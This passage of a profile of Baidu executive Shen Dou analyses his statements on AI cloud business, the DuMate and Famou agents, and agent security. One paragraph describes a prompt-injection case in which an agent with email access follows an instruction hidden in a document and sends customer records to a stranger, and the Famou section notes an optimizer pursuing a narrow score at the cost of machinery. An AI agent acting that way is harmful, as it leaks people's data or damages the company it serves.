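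According to 东方财富网's *百度Q3电话会* (2026), Baidu's management said that AI Cloud Infra's profit and margin had both risen and that the company expected to recover its investment sooner. This is compatible with the fall in Baidu's overall profit, since a cloud business can become more profitable and still earn less per yuan of revenue than advertising did.

### DuMate's users

Baidu launched DuMate, an office agent, on 22 March 2026 and added a version for companies in June. In July it had 6.74 million monthly desktop users, according to Li Zhe, 1,064 percent more than in June. This made it the second most popular office agent on desktops in China, behind Tencent's WorkBuddy with 11.15 million. In November Li Xinma put DuMate's monthly users at 9.77 million, up 1,567.5 percent on the previous quarter.

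Both growth rates imply that DuMate had slightly under 600,000 users in June. Most of the increase therefore probably happened in July, when users rose more than elevenfold, and growth was much slower afterwards. The two counts may not cover exactly the same devices, but they imply nearly the same June figure.

DuMate ranked only tenth among China's AI apps in September 2026, according to QuestMobile figures reported in 快马财媒's *AI收入首超53%股价却创出新低，百度还在替算力打工* (2026). ByteDance's Doubao ranked first, with 419 million monthly users. Doubao is a general assistant that reaches a much wider public, so WorkBuddy and Kuku are fairer comparisons. Baidu said in November that Kuku had 50 million monthly users worldwide. Li Zhe had earlier quoted a company figure of more than 100 million, and it is not clear why the two differ. Even on the lower figure, Wang's agent had about five times as many users as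 Shen's.

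## What he has said about deploying AI and keeping it secure

Most of Shen's public statements about AI since 2025 come from speeches at Baidu's own events, where he is also selling its cloud. On 28 August 2025, at the Baidu Cloud Intelligence Conference, he said companies now expected AI infrastructure to create value directly, not only to cut costs, according to Deep News' *Baidu's Shen Dou* (2025). He said most companies needed only one website to show information, but a single job might need dozens of agents. AI cloud would then, he said, become a "profit center" for the companies that bought it.

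He made a similar argument in Shenzhen on 20 September 2026, saying that agents should help companies create new products and services as well as save money, according to 证券时报's *百度沈抖* (2026). Yet the examples in his speeches are mostly about saving time. At Baidu's AI Day in July 2026, he described a team that had used DuMate to shorten its projects by 30 percent and halve its repetitive work, according to ITBear's *百度沈抖展望智能体时代* (2026).

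### Forecasts

Shen made his best-known forecast in a July 2026 interview with Huxiu, summarized by 杨 (2026) in *百度沈抖：为每位员工每月发放 1000 元额度，体验市面主流大模型产品*. He said AI would be deeply involved in 90 percent of work, helping people without fully replacing them. The summary doesn't include a date by which this would happen or a definition of deep involvement, so the forecast is hard to test.

His forecast also changed within weeks. On 12 August, according to 紫牛新闻's *百度沈抖：AI为中国科技创新打开新机会* (2026), he said AI "may" be deeply involved in 90 percent of tasks in production and daily life, a broader but more cautious claim. On 16 September he divided a company's tasks into three groups and said agents would eventually absorb all three.

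Shen also told Huxiu that agents would come into use in large numbers in the second half of 2026. Some evidence for this comes from the insurer Taikang, which installed Baidu's agent platform in April and by September had more than 3,500 agents using 20 billion tokens a day, according to 智东西's *打造产业智能体操作系统* (2026). That is about 5.7 million tokens per agent per day, so the agents are heavily used, but the figures don't show how many tasks they completed correctly. 连线Insight's *逃离Agent坟场* (2026), an article friendly to Baidu, described companies abandoning agents that had worked in demonstrations but failed in real business. Shen said that the "last mile", fitting an agent to a company's own systems and rules, was very hard.

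A better measure would be daily active agents (DAA), which Shen promoted at AI Day. It counts the agents that take on work and deliver results. Robin Li had introduced it in May. Li Zhe pointed out in Huxiu that, as of 1 September, Baidu had never published its own DAA figure and its main competitors used other measures.

Shen forecast that there would be more than three billion industrial agents in 2030 and that running their models would take over 100 gigawatts of power. That is about 33 watts per agent around the clock. IDC expects 2.2 billion active agents of all kinds by then. Shen's figure is higher although it covers a narrower group, perhaps because he also counts inactive agents.

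### Getting staff to use AI

Shen told Huxiu that forcing employees to use AI rarely works. Baidu instead gives each employee RMB 1,000 a month to try any of the main AI models on the market, for any purpose and with no link to performance reviews. He expects people to keep using the tools once they find them helpful.

This is a sensible way to let staff compare products, and it is based on something Baidu does. But employees who try outside models may paste company documents into them, and Yang does not mention any rules about that.

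### Sales claims

In August 2025 Shen said that over 65 percent of state-owned enterprises "implementing large models" had chosen Baidu's cloud, as had 95 percent of mainstream car companies implementing them. These percentages exclude companies that had not adopted large models. A company can also use several suppliers, so Baidu's competitors could quote high percentages too.

By September 2026 the figures were 80 percent of the state-owned enterprises under central government and 100 percent of mainstream carmakers. Shen said these companies were working with Baidu to bring agents into production, 智东西 reported. But three weeks earlier, 紫牛新闻's *百度沈抖：用户增长近9倍后，更重要的是产品体验* (2026) had given 80 percent as the share of these state-owned enterprises that Baidu AI Cloud had served over the past 11 years. Some of them presumably bought ordinary cloud services long before Baidu sold agents, so the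 80 percent is better read as a count of past and present cloud customers than as a measure of how many use agents.

### Three kinds of agent

Shen set out his three groups of tasks at the Intelligent Economy Forum on 16 September 2026, with a different kind of agent for each.

| Share of tasks | Type of task | Agent | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Daily operations, such as gathering information | General | DuMate |
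| 30% | Specialist work with methods that many companies share, such as coding or marketing | Specialist | Famou |
| 50% | Core business that depends on the company's own data and rules | Custom-built | Taikang's compliance agent |

Taikang's agent handles applications for sales activities, which staff used to check item by item against rules that changed often. The agent reads the application, finds the rules that apply and judges each point, giving reasons. A human reviewer then confirms the result. Another insurer could not simply copy this agent, because that insurer's rules would be different.

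The only support for the percentages is a statement in 钛媒体's *百度智能云行业首次提出产业智能体操作系统* (2026) that Shen based them on three years' experience of deploying AI. Reports of the speech do not mention how many companies he looked at or how he counted. It is also unclear whether 50 percent means half of all tasks, working hours or value. The shares would surely differ between a power company and an advertising agency. The division is useful for deciding what kind of agent a task needs, but the percentages are best treated as a rough guess. They also suit Baidu, which used the same forum to present a platform for building custom agents, the kind Shen gave the largest share.

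Shen worried most that companies would buy all three kinds of agents and find that the agents could not share data or work together. He proposed an "operating system" for agents that would receive a task, choose the agents, connect them to the company's data and tools, and assign computing power. The general agent would coordinate the others. In his example, a fund manager asks DuMate to research exchange-traded funds. DuMate collects market data, narrows the list, and uses the firm's internal systems to examine the remaining funds. The manager then decides what to buy.

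He also said that no agent should exist just for office work, although Baidu had presented DuMate as an office tool in July. 连线Insight quotes him as expecting office work to become a background ability that people use while doing something else.

### Agents and the cloud

At a DuMate event on 27 August 2026, Shen said that competition between agents would ultimately be competition between AI clouds, because agents need long chains of reasoning, isolated environments to run in, permission controls and the capacity to handle many tasks at once.

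One of his cases, from the utility China Southern Power Grid, helps explain this. When a sensor reports that a reactor (a coil used to control voltage or current) is too hot, an agent decides whether the equipment is really faulty. It looks up the model and repair history in different systems, fills in a work order and starts the repair process. The AI model has to run several times for one alarm, with each answer affecting the next step, and a hot day might set off hundreds of alarms at once. The agent needs access to the repair records but not to the payroll. If it writes code, the code should run in a sandbox, an isolated space where a mistake can't damage other systems.

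Cloud companies already supply computing on demand, keep each customer's data separate and control access. Shen is right that agents need these services. But Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance have clouds too, so the best cloud won't necessarily produce the best agents.

Li Zhe objects in Huxiu that all of Shen's business lines rest on ERNIE, which is no longer in the first tier, and that reorganizing the cloud business can't make up for a weaker model. Long chains of reasoning make this problem worse. Suppose a model gets each step right 95 percent of the time and a task has 20 steps. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing without a mistake is

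0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

With a model that is right 99 percent of the time, the chance is about 82 percent. A small difference between models on a single step therefore becomes a large difference on the whole task. Good software around the model can catch some errors, but it has more to catch if the model is weak.

Shen replies that chips, cloud, models and agents have to work together, and that Baidu has all four. This can make agents faster and cheaper. Baidu reported in September that improvements to its software had at least tripled performance on long chains of reasoning in six months. 连线Insight describes the benefit as fewer rounds, shorter waits and less computing. These improvements don't necessarily mean that agents get more answers right.

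Qianfan now offers more than 150 models, including some from other developers. Those are a better answer to Li Zhe, but they weaken the argument for having all four layers. A customer who runs another developer's model on Baidu's cloud benefits little from Baidu having its own, and may be able to run the same model on a competitor's cloud. Shen also told Huxiu that competitors were already filling the gaps in their own layers and called the next three years a critical window, which suggests that Baidu's advantage may not last.

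The disagreement is about why agents fail. Shen said in September that the industry's biggest mistake of the past three years had been to assume that more capable models would lead directly to economic growth. He argued that models had improved quickly without a clear rise in GDP because companies had not connected them to their core business. If he is right, Baidu can do well with a second-tier model by being good at connecting it. But if agents fail mainly because their models make mistakes, ERNIE matters more than the cloud. China Southern Power Grid is some evidence for Shen's view, since the agents there depended on Baidu first organizing the data on equipment, alarms and repairs, but it is only one case and Baidu chose it.

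### What "security" means in his speeches

The Chinese word 安全 can mean both security and safety. Shen uses it mainly for the practical conditions an agent must meet before a company will let it into its systems. The agent has to run stably, protect data and stay within its permissions, and the company has to be able to trace what it did. At AI Day he listed cost, permissions and data security as problems that agents make harder. At the Baidu World conference on 12 November 2026, he said a cloud must combine security with computing power, models and data for each task, according to 机器之心's *AI自进化不止刷榜！百度智能云把RSI带进产业一线* (2026).

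DoNews' notice of DuMate's launch (2026) lists a security sandbox, authorization of operations and control of permissions. If an employee asks DuMate to tidy a folder of contracts, permission control should keep it out of other folders, and authorization should make it ask before it deletes anything. The sandbox should stop faulty code from affecting the rest of the computer. Companies that build their own agents on DuMate's platform can also install them on private systems, which gives the companies more control over their data.

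For larger numbers of agents, Baidu has a service called Agent Cloud. It manages every agent's identity and permissions in one place, records each step an agent takes and monitors its main performance measures as it runs. The service can start tens of thousands of sandboxes in a fraction of a second.

These protections are useful against an agent that tries to reach systems or data it isn't allowed to use, but weaker against one that does harm with access it legitimately has. For example, an agent allowed to read customer records and send email could follow an instruction hidden in a document and send the records to a stranger. The log would help the company find out what happened, but only after the records had been sent.

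In Shenzhen on 20 September, Shen said companies would have to rebuild cooperation between departments, responsibilities and risk control around tasks, according to 证券时报's *百度沈抖：产业智能体会纵向穿透企业经营系统、IT系统和底层资源*. This was the closest he came to addressing who is responsible for an agent's mistakes. When a task crosses several departments, it can easily end up that nobody is. The report does not say how he would divide the responsibility.

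In press reports of six of his speeches, he says nothing about harmful content produced by models, government regulation of AI, alignment (making an AI system's goals match what people intend) or loss of human control. The speeches are the conference address of August 2025, the AI Day speech of July 2026, and two each from August and September 2026. The reports are short and don't cover 2023 or 2024, so he may have discussed these subjects elsewhere. The closest he came in an earlier interview was in 2021, when he told Cui that closed platforms sometimes spread misinformation, but he was talking about internet companies in general.

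### Famou

Questions of control matter most for the agent Famou (伐谋), because Baidu describes it as "self-evolving". Shen explained how it works on 12 August 2026. Many technical problems have far more possible solutions than people can try, so engineers tend to settle for one that is better than its close alternatives but not the best overall. With Famou, the user sets a goal, rules, resource limits and a way of scoring solutions. The agent then proposes and tests solutions, keeps the better ones and improves them again.

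The car-design company IAT (阿尔特) connected Famou to its airflow simulation software to look for car shapes with less drag. Famou found a better solution after about 120 rounds, and the time needed to assess a design fell from hours to seconds. In a chip-design project with Lixin (立芯科技), Famou cut the rounds needed to optimize two test designs from 29 to 11 and from 36 to 20, 机器之心 reported.

In these cases Famou improved a design or a method, but did not rewrite the AI model it runs on. 机器之心 nevertheless places it under recursive self-improvement, the idea that AI could help build better AI, which then does the same. Li Annan, who runs the product, divides the path into three stages: automatic search for better solutions, continuous learning from real-world results, and an AI that improves itself and becomes more capable in general. Many of Famou's earlier projects belong to the first stage,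 and Li Annan regards the third as a distant goal.

Even the first stage has a risk, because the agent improves whatever the user chose to score. If a factory scores a schedule only on speed, Famou may find one that wears out the machines. Famou 3.0, which Baidu presented in November, tests proposals in a separate environment, and a person decides whether to use them. It also keeps earlier versions of its algorithms so the company can go back to them.

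That description of the safeguards comes from 机器之心, whose article does not attribute it to Shen. In the report of his August speech, he discusses only Famou's benefits. Human review may become harder as the product spreads. Famou's team wants it to work more independently because keeping engineers at every customer's site costs too much. The people who remain would then have more proposals to check.
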